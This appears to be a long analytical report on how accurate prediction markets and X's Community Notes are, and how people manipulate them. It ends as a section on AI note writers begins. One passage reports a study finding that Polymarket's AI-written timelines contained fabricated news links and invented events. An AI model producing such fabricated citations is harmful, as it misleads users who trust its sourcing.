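The simplest score is the hit rate, the share of contracts whose price is on the right side of 50 cents. It treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as equally good if the event happens. The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A contract trading at 63 cents scores (0.63 − 1)² = 0.137 if the event happens and 0.63² = 0.397 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

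Exaggerating a forecast worsens its average score under this rule, where lower scores are better. When the true chance is 63%, a forecast of 63% scores 0.233 on average, while a forecast of 90% scores 0.306.

The hit rate and the Brier score can rank the same two markets in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | Cautious market | Bold market |
|---|---|---|
| Event A (happened) | 55% | 95% |
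| Event B (happened) | 55% | 95% |
| Event C (did not happen) | 45% | 5% |
| Event D (did not happen) | 45% | 55% |
| Hit rate | 100% | 75% |
| Brier score | 0.203 | 0.078 |

Many studies report calibration instead. A market is well calibrated if events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that a forecaster who gives every sports team a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated and completely uninformative. The Brier score avoids this problem because it combines calibration with other things:

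Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

Separation measures how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and equals 0.25 if half of them do. The forecaster who always says 50% then has no calibration error and no separation, and scores 0.25. If another forecaster gives half the events an 80% chance and the other half 20%, and the events in each group happen at those rates, her separation is 0.3² = 0.09 and she scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

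### Why studies of the 2024 election disagree

In *Prediction Markets?* (2025), Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. They found that 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, predicted the outcome better than chance. The figure was 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had far more money and no such limit.

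The mix of contracts explains part of the gap. Polymarket, and to a lesser extent Kalshi, offered many niche bets, such as on a candidate's exact winning margin or whether he would say a particular word in a speech. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), these markets were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang controlled for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket didn't differ significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

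An exchange's hit rate can depend heavily on its mix of contracts. Suppose prices on every exchange are right for 90% of ordinary election contracts and 55% of niche ones. An exchange where one contract in ten is niche has a hit rate of about 87%, while one where six in ten are niche has a hit rate of 69%, even though the two are equally accurate on each kind of contract.

The three percentages may also refer to different times. The revised abstract of *Prediction Markets?* gives PredictIt's 93% as of the eve of the election, but describes the other two as averages among all active political markets. If those averages include earlier weeks, when forecasting was harder, the comparison favours PredictIt. None of the three figures measures calibration, although *Price as Focal Point* (2026) treats them as calibration measures.

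*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared forecasters on the same contracts over the same days, and the ranking reversed. In the presidential race, four markets without a low limit on stakes had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt scored 0.219, and three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

The big markets' apparently clear win rests on a single outcome. A forecaster who gave Donald Trump a steady 59% chance would have scored 0.168 because he won. If he had lost, the forecaster would have scored 0.348, worse than the 0.25 for a model that gave him 50%. Kalshi also outscored the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so they are closer to one test than to seven.

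Kalshi's better scores in 19 Senate races are stronger evidence. In 24 House districts, where its contracts had attracted less than $250,000 in total, the model run by the website FiveThirtyEight scored better than Kalshi (0.192 against 0.241). Kalshi supplied its own trading data for the paper.

Outside elections, market prices have forecast some subjects well and others badly. Decker found that prediction markets consistently beat every kind of forecast in his comparison except sports betting odds, which also come from markets. But Polymarket's forecasts of flu hospitalisations and measles cases in the United States in 2025 and 2026 didn't outperform standard benchmarks.

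Polymarket also lets people bet on whether a company will beat analysts' forecasts of its earnings. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that Polymarket's prices were right 78% of the time one day before the announcement, compared with 62% for the analysts. But large American companies typically beat analysts' forecasts about three-quarters of the time, so someone who always bet "yes" might have done almost as well as the market.

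### Who makes prices accurate

Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Howard Kung and Theis Ingerslev Jensen tested the usual explanation for accurate prices, which is that a market pools what a large and varied crowd knows. They used the records of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts, which traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. They concluded that about 3% of accounts earned profits persistently and accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The other accounts produced most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and their losses funded the skilled minority's profits.

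Persistence matters because luck alone produces many winners in a group this large. If 1.7 million people each made ten even bets at random, about 1,660 would win all ten. Gomez-Cram reports that the minority's trades also predicted later prices and final outcomes, which is stronger evidence of skill than a list of winners.

*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 1% of Polymarket's wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded, but warns that trading so much doesn't make their owners better informed. Only three of the 100 wallets that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded on the most events.

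Kalshi's records from 2024 show more directly why an unrepresentative crowd can still produce a good price. Its election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Critics had argued that such a group would overrate Trump. Crane and Strumpf found instead that people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, and earned the lowest returns. Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the politics of their home areas didn't predict which side they took. (The returns prove less than the trading patterns, because everyone who bet on Trump did well that year.)

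PredictIt's limit on stakes seems to have weakened this effect, since a well-informed trader who can stake only $850 can't do much to offset hundreds of loyal supporters. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats placed 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans placed 58%.

The wisdom of crowds describes these markets poorly. Condorcet's theorem requires many competent judges, but a prediction market can work with a few people who know the answer, provided they have enough money and others will bet against them. The crowd mainly contributes by losing money, which gives informed people a reason to take part. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most users end up competing against professionals, and that they often lose more than they would in traditional gambling.

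Some of the minority's skill may also be of little use to the public. Gomez-Cram notes that these traders react to news the moment it arrives. Trading on a court ruling three seconds before everyone else earns the trader a profit, but people who follow the price learn about the ruling only three seconds sooner.

If a small group sets prices, extra money from everyone else shouldn't improve them much. Clinton and Huang found that busier markets were no more accurate than quiet ones of the same type. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) found that higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets lasting at least 90 days, but not in shorter ones. Neither comparison can show that volume affects accuracy, because people may prefer to bet on unusually hard or unusually easy questions.

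Decker avoided this problem with a natural experiment. Suppose two people bet on opposite sides of an evenly matched election, and one of them usually bets on New York's weather while the other usually bets on basketball. Whoever wins will tend to spend some of the winnings on their usual subject, so whether the weather or the basketball markets receive more money depends on luck. Decker found that in the short run, such windfalls had no effect on prices, and therefore none on accuracy. They might still matter in the long run, because someone who expects a bigger market could decide to build a better forecasting model.

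### Pushing prices and inflating volume

The theory that manipulators attract informed traders predicts that distorted prices will recover. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) tested this in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* They placed bets at random to push prices up or down in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, and recorded the prices every hour. The distortions faded but were still detectable 60 days later. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities for comparison.

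Manifold's users couldn't earn real money by correcting prices, so a large real-money market would probably recover from manipulation faster. But many contracts on real-money exchanges attract very little trading. Prices can also stay wrong when no one is manipulating them. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and points out that a distortion can survive if few informed traders oppose it.

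Outsiders often can't tell manipulation from conviction. When Trump's price on Polymarket rose well above his standing in the polls in October 2024, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was probably manipulating it. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the main buyer's identity and motive became known. The buyer was a French trader who had paid for his own polls, which is the kind of research prediction markets are supposed to reward.

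Sethi also worked with Allen Sirolly, Hongyao Ma and Yash Kanoria on a 2025 Columbia University study of wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Polymarket charged no fee on most trades and let anyone open several accounts, so wash trading cost almost nothing. Some users probably hoped Polymarket would one day give valuable tokens to its most active customers. The four researchers looked for groups of accounts that traded mostly with each other and rarely held a position until the event was over. They estimated that wash trades made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years. The share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at around 20% that October.

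Wash trades make it look as though more people have examined a question, but they don't necessarily move the price, because the same person is buying and selling. They may also partly explain why volume is only weakly related to accuracy, since trades that nobody meant to profit from can't make a market more accurate.

### Changing the event or the ruling

Some events are cheap to influence. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied Polymarket contracts, introduced in February 2026, on whether Bitcoin's price will rise over a five-minute period. A fairly small purchase of Bitcoin could decide who wins if the price has barely moved and only seconds remain, but it would be a waste of money if the price has already risen sharply.

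They therefore compared contracts that were still within 10 cents of an even bet about ten seconds before the end with contracts that were already lopsided. Their data cover some 13,500 periods up to early April 2026. For close contracts, the surge in Bitcoin trading on the exchange Binance during the last ten seconds was nearly four times as large as for lopsided ones. About a quarter of the final price movement then reversed within ten seconds, compared with 8% after lopsided contracts. (These figures leave out periods in which a fifteen-minute contract ended at the same moment.)

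Price moves caused by real news about Bitcoin rarely reverse within ten seconds, so the reversals suggest that the trading itself moved the price. They don't prove intent to manipulate the price, because a firm that has sold many of these contracts might buy Bitcoin at the last moment to limit its losses. Fifteen-minute contracts on their own showed a much smaller surge and no extra reversal. That fits the researchers' model, in which a manipulator's expected profit shrinks towards zero as ordinary trading before the contract ends increases.

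A bettor can also profit from a false record of the event. Polymarket used an online war map by the Institute for the Study of War to settle a bet on whether Russian forces would advance into the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. I2SC's *Prediction Markets for Science* (2026) describes how an unauthorised edit to the map showed an advance, and a few bettors made a return of 33,000%, which means they paid about a third of a cent for each contract that returned $1.

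Polymarket's procedure for settling disputed outcomes has its own weakness. Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on what happened. Each token carries one vote, and people who vote with the majority earn a reward. In March 2025 the token holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries hadn't signed one. A single holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its own guidance but refused refunds. In July the token holders decided that President Volodymyr Zelensky had not worn a suit before the end of June, though many news outlets had called his outfit at a NATO summit a suit. People had traded more than $200 million on that question.

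Token holders may own contracts on the questions they decide, so they can profit from their own decisions. The reward for agreeing with the majority doesn't solve this, because a voter who expects most of the others to say that Zelensky didn't wear a suit does best by saying the same, regardless of what he wore.

Bad resolutions also distort accuracy studies in which researchers score prices against the official result. When traders foresee a wrong ruling and the price moves towards it, the price gets a good Brier score even though it was a poor forecast of what actually happened.

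### Trading on secrets

People who know a secret can profit without manipulating anything. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked for signs of such trading in all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It focused on longshot bets, which it defined as purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, such bets should win at most 35% of the time.

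Of 66,425 longshot bets, 14% won. The win rate was about 24% for both elections and politicians' speeches, and 52% for military and defence markets.

One of these markets asked whether the United States would attack Iran by a given day in June 2025. Eight accounts made successful longshot bets before the strike on 21 June, together earning $1.8 million. Asterisk cites the same week as a success for forecasting, because prediction markets put the chance of a strike at 58% while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. The price may have been good partly because someone who knew the military plans was betting on the strike.

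The Collective says a high success rate doesn't prove insider trading. Traders may have underestimated how often governments would use force in those years. The bets also aren't independent, because a strike on Saturday settles the contracts for Saturday, Sunday and Monday the same way. Some traders run bots that search for suspicious bets and copy them, so one insider can produce a cluster of winners.

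Part of the evidence on timing is weaker than it looks. Winning longshot bets generally outnumbered losing ones in the last 12 hours before military markets closed, but many of these markets close as soon as an attack happens. Counting back from such a close selects bets placed just before an attack, when any "yes" bet was bound to win.

Insiders make prices more accurate, which may appeal to people who read the prices but don't trade. But ordinary traders will eventually stop betting against people who already know the answer, and an official with a large bet on an attack has a personal reason to support one.

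### Why growth has informed the public so little

Gomez-Cram reports that trading on prediction markets increased 130-fold from 2024 to 2025 and reached $13 billion a month. Most of this trading has little to do with public knowledge. According to Asterisk, sports account for roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's.

Writing in Asterisk, the head of an AI forecasting company judged 6,797 of about 194,000 markets potentially useful, for example because they tracked the risk of war or the effects of a policy. Trading in these peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and had slipped to about $466 million by early 2026. Their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. The selection is one person's judgment, and it leaves out all weather markets, which farmers might find useful. Even with a broader selection,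 sports markets would have far more trading.

The informed minority helps explain this, because skilled traders go where other people are willing to lose money. Millions of people bet on football for fun, but few bet on hospital admissions, so an epidemiologist with a better forecast would have almost nobody to win money from. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets in 2021 attracted about $8,000 each. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and they did.

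Traders also prefer short contracts, which tie up money for less time, and narrow ones, which offer bigger payouts. In a sample of Polymarket contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, the Collective found that a "yes" cost 43 cents on average when the period was longer than a week and 10 cents when it was a single day. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet earns about $1,325 on the longer contract and $9,000 on the one-day contract. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Polymarket users at every level of experience tend to lose money on such cheap contracts, so an event priced at 3 cents probably has less than a 3% chance of happening.

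In heavily traded markets, the price often repeats what other sources already show. Asterisk found that interest-rate decisions made up 85% of the volume in markets that help people interpret economic news. Financial markets and professional economists already forecast those decisions. Heavily traded markets update faster, but a story usually has to be in the news before many people will bet on it, so prices are better at tracking known risks than at revealing new ones.

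A price also comes without an explanation. Polymarket has tried to provide one through AI-written timelines of news events, with an account of how each event moved the price. Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism downloaded every timeline on markets with at least $1 million at stake, which covered 152 markets and contained more than 65,000 entries. *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that 353 links to Associated Press stories were false, which the agency confirmed.

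One timeline entry stated that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president, which she had never done. Another cited the Financial Times as reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal, but the newspaper had reported that the two countries were "edging closer". The link in that entry led to a site in a pro-Russian propaganda network. The timelines cited sites in that network more than a thousand times.

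The false links are a small fraction of all entries, but the count covers only one kind of error and one news agency. The price movements in the timelines were real, so an invented event could look confirmed. Traders have a financial reason to correct a bad price, but not the paragraph underneath it. Polymarket labels the timelines experimental and says they are not used to resolve bets.

### Which claims a market can check

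A prediction market can check a claim only if someone will settle it clearly and within a fairly short time. "Parliament will pass this bill by June" is suitable, but "This bill will make the country fairer" isn't, because no event will settle it. "This bill will reduce poverty within 20 years" could be settled in principle, but few people will tie up their money for that long, and economists will probably still disagree about what caused the result.

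Most claims that need checking on social media are about things that have already happened, such as whether a photograph is genuine. A market on that question would need someone to rule on the answer. If that person is reliable and quick, readers can wait for the ruling and don't need the market. If not, traders will bet on the ruling rather than the truth, as they did in the market on whether Zelensky wore a suit.

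Markets are more useful when a proper check is possible but expensive. Anna Dreber, Thomas Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on whether published psychology findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The prices were on the right side of 50% for 29 of 41 findings (71%), while a survey of the participants taken beforehand was right for 58%. The bets could be settled only because other scientists did the experiments. A sponsor with less money could open markets on 100 findings, repeat the experiments for ten chosen at random, and return the stakes on the rest. Traders wouldn't know which ten would be tested, so they would have a reason to price all 100 carefully, though the sponsor might have to add money to make the effort worthwhile.

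## What rating records show about Community Notes

Community Notes can correct a post as soon as enough raters from both camps accept a note, whereas a prediction market needs someone to settle each question. Outside researchers using X's public data have found that published notes are usually accurate and slow the spread of the posts they correct, but that most misleading posts never get a note, particularly during elections.

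### How accurate published notes are

The 97% accuracy figure that X's team cites comes from a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA by Allen and colleagues at the University of California San Diego. They started with 45,783 notes from the year after the system's worldwide launch, found 657 about COVID-19 vaccination and drew a random sample of 205. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, the reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist. The reviewers agreed about accuracy on 96% of the notes before discussing their differences. The paper's percentages correspond to 200 entirely accurate notes, four partly accurate and one wrong.

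Because the sample was random, the researchers couldn't have favoured good or bad notes. Allowing for chance, the true share of accurate notes about vaccines that year was probably between 94% and 99%. But vaccine notes were only 1.4% of all the notes, and they may have been unusually easy to get right. Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the notes typically addressed obvious misinformation. About half cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, but someone writing a note about a battlefield video from that morning has no such studies to cite.

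The paper also doesn't show how much bridging contributed, because the reviewers didn't judge notes that weren't published. If most writers were careful anyway, a simple vote might have worked nearly as well. Some proposed notes are bad. Columbia Journalism Review describes one that claimed MSNBC's footage of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The footage was recent, and the note never won enough support to appear. Screenshots of it spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim.

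### How much a note slows a post

Simply comparing posts with and without notes would be misleading because the two groups differ from the start. For example, popular posts attract more raters, so they are more likely to get a note. To account for this, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 on which someone had proposed a note. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, with weights chosen to nearly match the post's history of views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment its note appeared.

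Suppose a post has 400 reposts after five hours and 1,000 after ten, when a note appears. One post without a note had 200 and 600 reposts at those times, and another had 600 and 1,400, so their average matches the first post at both times. Two days later the average has reached 1,500, but the post with the note has only 1,270, so the note has apparently prevented 230 reposts. That is 46% of the 500 reposts the post would have gained after the note appeared, but only 15% of the 1,500 it would have had in total.

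The real estimates show a similar gap. Notes reduced later reposts by 46.1% and total reposts by 11.6%, because about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the average note appeared. The effect therefore depends heavily on speed:

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
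| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Likes fell about as much as reposts, but later views fell by only 13.5%, so most of the people who would have seen the post still saw it, with a correction attached. Very late notes seem to have revived interest in old posts, which gained 13.6% more new views than their synthetic controls.

Posts whose notes failed may still differ from the others in ways that their first hours don't reveal. Slaughter and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly, and then using posts on similar subjects, and the conclusions held. They also ran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour, as expected if the method works.

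Even with these checks, a drop in sharing could be attributed to a note when something else caused it. For example, a newspaper might expose a fake photograph just as raters agree on a note, and people might stop sharing the photograph because of the article. An experiment by X avoids this problem by comparing people who saw notes with a control group who didn't. Those who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post. The experiment measured individual decisions instead of overall spread, but together the two results make a strong case that notes work once they appear.

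### How many posts go without one

Mohammadi and colleagues counted 1.6 million proposed notes on about a million posts in the first four years of Community Notes. Only 8.3% of the notes reached helpful status, and those took an average of 26 hours to do so.

The 8.3% figure makes the system look worse than it is, because some proposed notes are wrong, others argue that a post needs no note, and a post needs only one good note. The share of posts that display a note is more informative. Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% eventually displayed one. Having more proposals doesn't guarantee that a note will be displayed. Donald Trump's 2023 post of his police mugshot attracted 90 proposed notes, and none had appeared by the time of the count.

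Somebody usually spots a false post quickly. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones received a debunking reply within two hours. Most of the delay in Community Notes therefore comes from writing a note and getting people to agree on it.

Baxter and colleagues say that counts like these understate the system's speed. A note about an image or video can appear automatically on every copy, sometimes within minutes of a new copy being posted, and researchers who count each note once often miss this. X also notifies people who engaged with a post before it received a note. Professional fact-checkers are often even slower. In the first days of the Israel–Hamas war, the median note took about five hours, while fact-checkers published some of the same corrections two to four days later.

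Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the share of notes that were published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Writers have also become less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Truong and colleagues worry that rejection is driving people away, as it did on Wikipedia, but it can't explain much of this decline, because having a first note published makes people only about 5% more likely to write another. Perhaps the people who joined later were less committed.

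These figures don't measure how many misleading posts the system misses, because they leave out posts that nobody wrote a note about. Measuring that requires starting with a list of false posts, as NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, did before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 93.1% of the false election claims in NewsGuard's study carried no note. Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 190. Elon Musk, X's owner, had spread at least four of the false claims, all without a note.

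NewsGuard selected the posts itself, so the percentage doesn't apply to false posts in general. It also doesn't separate posts that nobody tried to correct from posts whose notes failed. But the uncorrected posts had drawn millions of interactions, so a shortage of readers can't explain the result.

Earlier studies of elections found somewhat higher but still low coverage. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, cites one in which fewer than 15% of tweets containing disinformation about the 2024 European election had a visible note. In another, 29% of checkable tweets about that year's US election had one. These studies chose their posts differently, so the system hasn't necessarily become worse. Truong and colleagues cite a further study of misleading posts about the US election for which someone had written an accurate note. The note never appeared on 74% of them.

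Contributors also spend effort on posts that hardly need it. In a sample of election tweets that Poynter (2024) describes, the tweets with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and relatively uncontroversial. Another 41 notes were on spam about Twitter turning its like button into a ballot box.

### The Los Angeles ballot rumour

In June 2026, a false rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary spread widely on X even though dozens of people had written corrections. On the night after the vote, the Associated Press's automated feed picked up new votes for one group of candidates a minute before those for the rest. During that minute, news sites showed about 24,000 new votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate. Someone took a screenshot, and other users called it proof of fraud. An AP spokesperson told PolitiFact that the two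 updates together gave Pratt 21,870 votes, compared with 12,850 for the incumbent, Karen Bass.

*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examined 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim and had about 25 million views between them. The Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles reviewed the records and called the claim false. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing evidence such as the county's official results, but none of the 60 appeared.

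A tracking tool classified nearly all of these notes as deadlocked rather than short of ratings. Bad writing is an unlikely explanation for the deadlock, because at least a few of the 51 attempts by people and AI writers must have been clear and fair. DiResta concludes that when one political side is determined to believe a claim, its disagreement can block a basic fact-check.

The notes probably failed because citing a source helps only if raters trust it. Someone who thinks the county is rigging the count has no reason to accept the county's figures, and may see agreement between the AP and a federal prosecutor as further evidence of a plot. Andreou and Sirivianos found that trust in institutions divides raters in a way that is separate from the left-right divide, and the two divisions may have reinforced each other in this case.

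DiResta picked this case because the system had failed, so it doesn't show how often such deadlocks happen. She says that notes work very well on scams, AI-generated images and miracle cures, where neither political side has a stake. But the deadlock left X slower to respond than some of those profiting from the election. Prediction markets had paid some influencers to post about the election, and one of these companies, Kalshi, eventually asked its influencers to delete posts that cast doubt on the count.

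### The case for showing nothing

The builders of Community Notes would rather leave a correct note hidden than show one that only one camp accepts. They think the older approach to labeling failed partly because many people didn't want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading, and learned little from labels they considered biased. Baxter and colleagues add that people can often agree on a note, even about a bitterly divisive subject, if it makes a concrete point, such as that a video shows a bombing from two years earlier.

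Some evidence supports Community Notes. Slaughter and colleagues found that later reposts fell by 55% on right-leaning posts and 42% on left-leaning ones, although earlier research had suggested that notes would work less well on right-leaning posts because their readers might be more resistant to correction. The two groups of posts may also have differed in other ways. The need for agreement among raters has not led X to correct both parties equally often. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* describes an analysis of notes from January 2023 to June 2024, which found far more misleading content from Republicans than from Democrats.

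Baxter and colleagues also cite research finding that people trusted notes more than plain misinformation flags. This finding is weaker support for bridging because notes, unlike flags, explain what is wrong with a post. A professional fact-check with the same explanation and sources might earn as much trust.

The main weakness of their argument is the assumption that a missing note does no harm. Readers who have seen notes on other posts may assume that a post without one is accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and Slaughter and colleagues couldn't test for it. Many of the people who saw the Los Angeles rumour presumably had no strong view about it, and a note might have informed them even if committed partisans rejected it.

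Full Fact objects that Community Notes treats all posts alike, however much harm they could do. In research it cites on false rumours that fuelled riots in Britain in 2024, 78.9% of the posts studied had no visible note. It wants a fast track that brings in experts during emergencies. Fact-checkers have a financial interest in this argument, because Meta pays them through a programme that notes may replace. But the argument is a good one, because a delay that does little harm on a celebrity rumour could be dangerous during a riot.

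DiResta (2026) grants in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that consensus makes notes seem more legitimate, but says that well-supported corrections on intensely partisan subjects often don't appear. She supports Community Notes as an addition to professional fact-checking. The evidence so far favors this use over replacing fact-checkers. A platform could keep the bridging rule for notes and still link to official results during a vote count, with a label showing where the link came from.

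### Raters who act in bad faith

The requirement for agreement also helps people who want to suppress a correct note. Dishonest raters are hard to identify from real ratings, so Truong and colleagues ran X's scoring software on simulated raters. Each of their main datasets had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings distributed as unevenly as on X.

Roughly 40% of the notes that deserved to appear didn't, even when every rater was honest. The figure exceeded 80% when raters differed widely in how generous they were. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, only 1.3% of deserving notes failed to appear. The tests also differed in other settings, but missing ratings probably cause much of the loss.

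In some simulations, most of the published notes should not have appeared, because their true helpfulness or bias missed X's threshold. This doesn't contradict the JAMA paper, which measured something different: a note can miss the threshold, even narrowly, and still be accurate. When there were no dishonest raters and opinions weren't sharply divided, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared.

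The researchers then had some raters deliberately mark down good notes from one political side. When about 20% of raters did this, none of that side's deserving notes appeared, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from their own side, as few as 5% could block nine in ten of the targeted notes. X's software excludes raters whose judgments often differ from the final verdicts, but once there were enough dishonest raters to change those verdicts, it no longer excluded them.

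A group can matter on a single note with far fewer than 5% of X's raters, or about 58,000 people, because ratings are spread thinly across notes. If 40 people rate a note, five of them make up 12.5%.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked during the 2024 British election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected with the Conservative Party. The accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets and sometimes defended the tweets in identical words. An unusually high share of the notes lost their helpful status.

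The pattern is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't prove that the five accounts caused notes to lose their status. Notes about party leaders during an election are divisive, so many might have lost it anyway. Indicator also found that the group was sometimes right and didn't always succeed. Nobody has established who was behind the group. Indicator says this may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, though others may have gone unnoticed.

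A group could also try to get a bad note published. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to calculate how many extra ratings a coordinated group would need. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have crossed the publication threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. None of the notes that raters had already judged unhelpful could have done so. The estimated cost was about $30 a note, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts with verified phone numbers.

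These estimates cover only the core bridging formula. X also looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often and checks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, sometimes more. A bad note that appears also attracts new raters, who may vote it down. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in stressing its defences, but they also published an embarrassing result about it.

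The research led X to add another defence. X already asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and it now calculates a second score from those requested ratings alone. If the second score differs too much from the main one, the note doesn't appear. Members of a group can't count on X to ask them about the note they want to promote. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, the group would need about a hundred times as many accounts, which would raise the cost from about $30 to about $3,000 a note.

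Most of these defences keep bad notes from appearing but do little to protect good ones from removal. The new check can hold back a note with suspicious support, but it doesn't restore one that a group has voted down. Detecting accounts that act together could help with both problems. The British case was an attempt to remove notes, so the defences seem to be weaker against the better-documented threat.

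Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in published notes from one side. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from around 20% to about 1%. Honest but stubborn raters could produce a similar drop, so it would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove an attack.

Some contributors may have commercial motives. Mohammadi and colleagues found that one account had written 33,186 notes, mostly warnings about cryptocurrency scams and fake accounts. It linked only to one antivirus service's website, which became the fourth most cited source in English-language notes. The warnings may well have been useful, and the public data don't show who ran the account or why.

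### The versions at Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Researchers know much less about similar systems at other companies. Truong and colleagues say that neither Meta nor TikTok lets outsiders examine its data, and that TikTok uses the same core algorithm as X. But Selvam and colleagues know of only two companies, X and Meta, that have publicly disclosed their algorithms. TikTok reported more than 80,000 contributors in July 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many false videos they corrected. Google hasn't disclosed how YouTube's version chooses notes.

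Meta reported that by September 2025, about six months after it launched Community Notes in America, some 70,000 contributors had written about 15,000 notes, of which 900 had appeared. That is 6%, close to the share on X, and only about five notes a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The similar percentages suggest that Meta has the same difficulty getting notes published, but the cause could be different. Meta's system is new and may have too few active raters, in which case the share should rise as the system grows.

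Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. The Straits Times reports that Meta's Oversight Board, a body the company funds to review its moderation decisions, considers notes an inadequate replacement.

Replacing fact-checkers could also make the notes worse. Full Fact reports that one in 27 proposed notes on X links to a fact-checking organisation, and that these notes are more likely to appear and appear sooner. If Meta stops paying for fact-checks, note writers may lose some of their most useful sources. Bridging may also need adjusting for Latin America. Political divisions in Chile and Mexico differ, so placing all the raters on one line could give a wrong picture of which of them disagree.

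Nobody outside these companies has been able to repeat the main studies of X on the other platforms, so there is no good evidence that notes there are as accurate as X's or reduce sharing as much. Accuracy would be fairly easy to check if Meta released a list of its published notes, which users can already see beneath individual posts. Independent reviewers could then judge a random sample.

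## AI writers judged by human raters on X

Most misleading posts on X never get a Community Note, and AI can at least increase the number of notes written. Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI should write notes but not rate them. They reasoned that readers' trust in Community Notes depends much more on who rates the notes than on who writes them. They also proposed training models on the ratings, so that the models could learn what people with different views find helpful.

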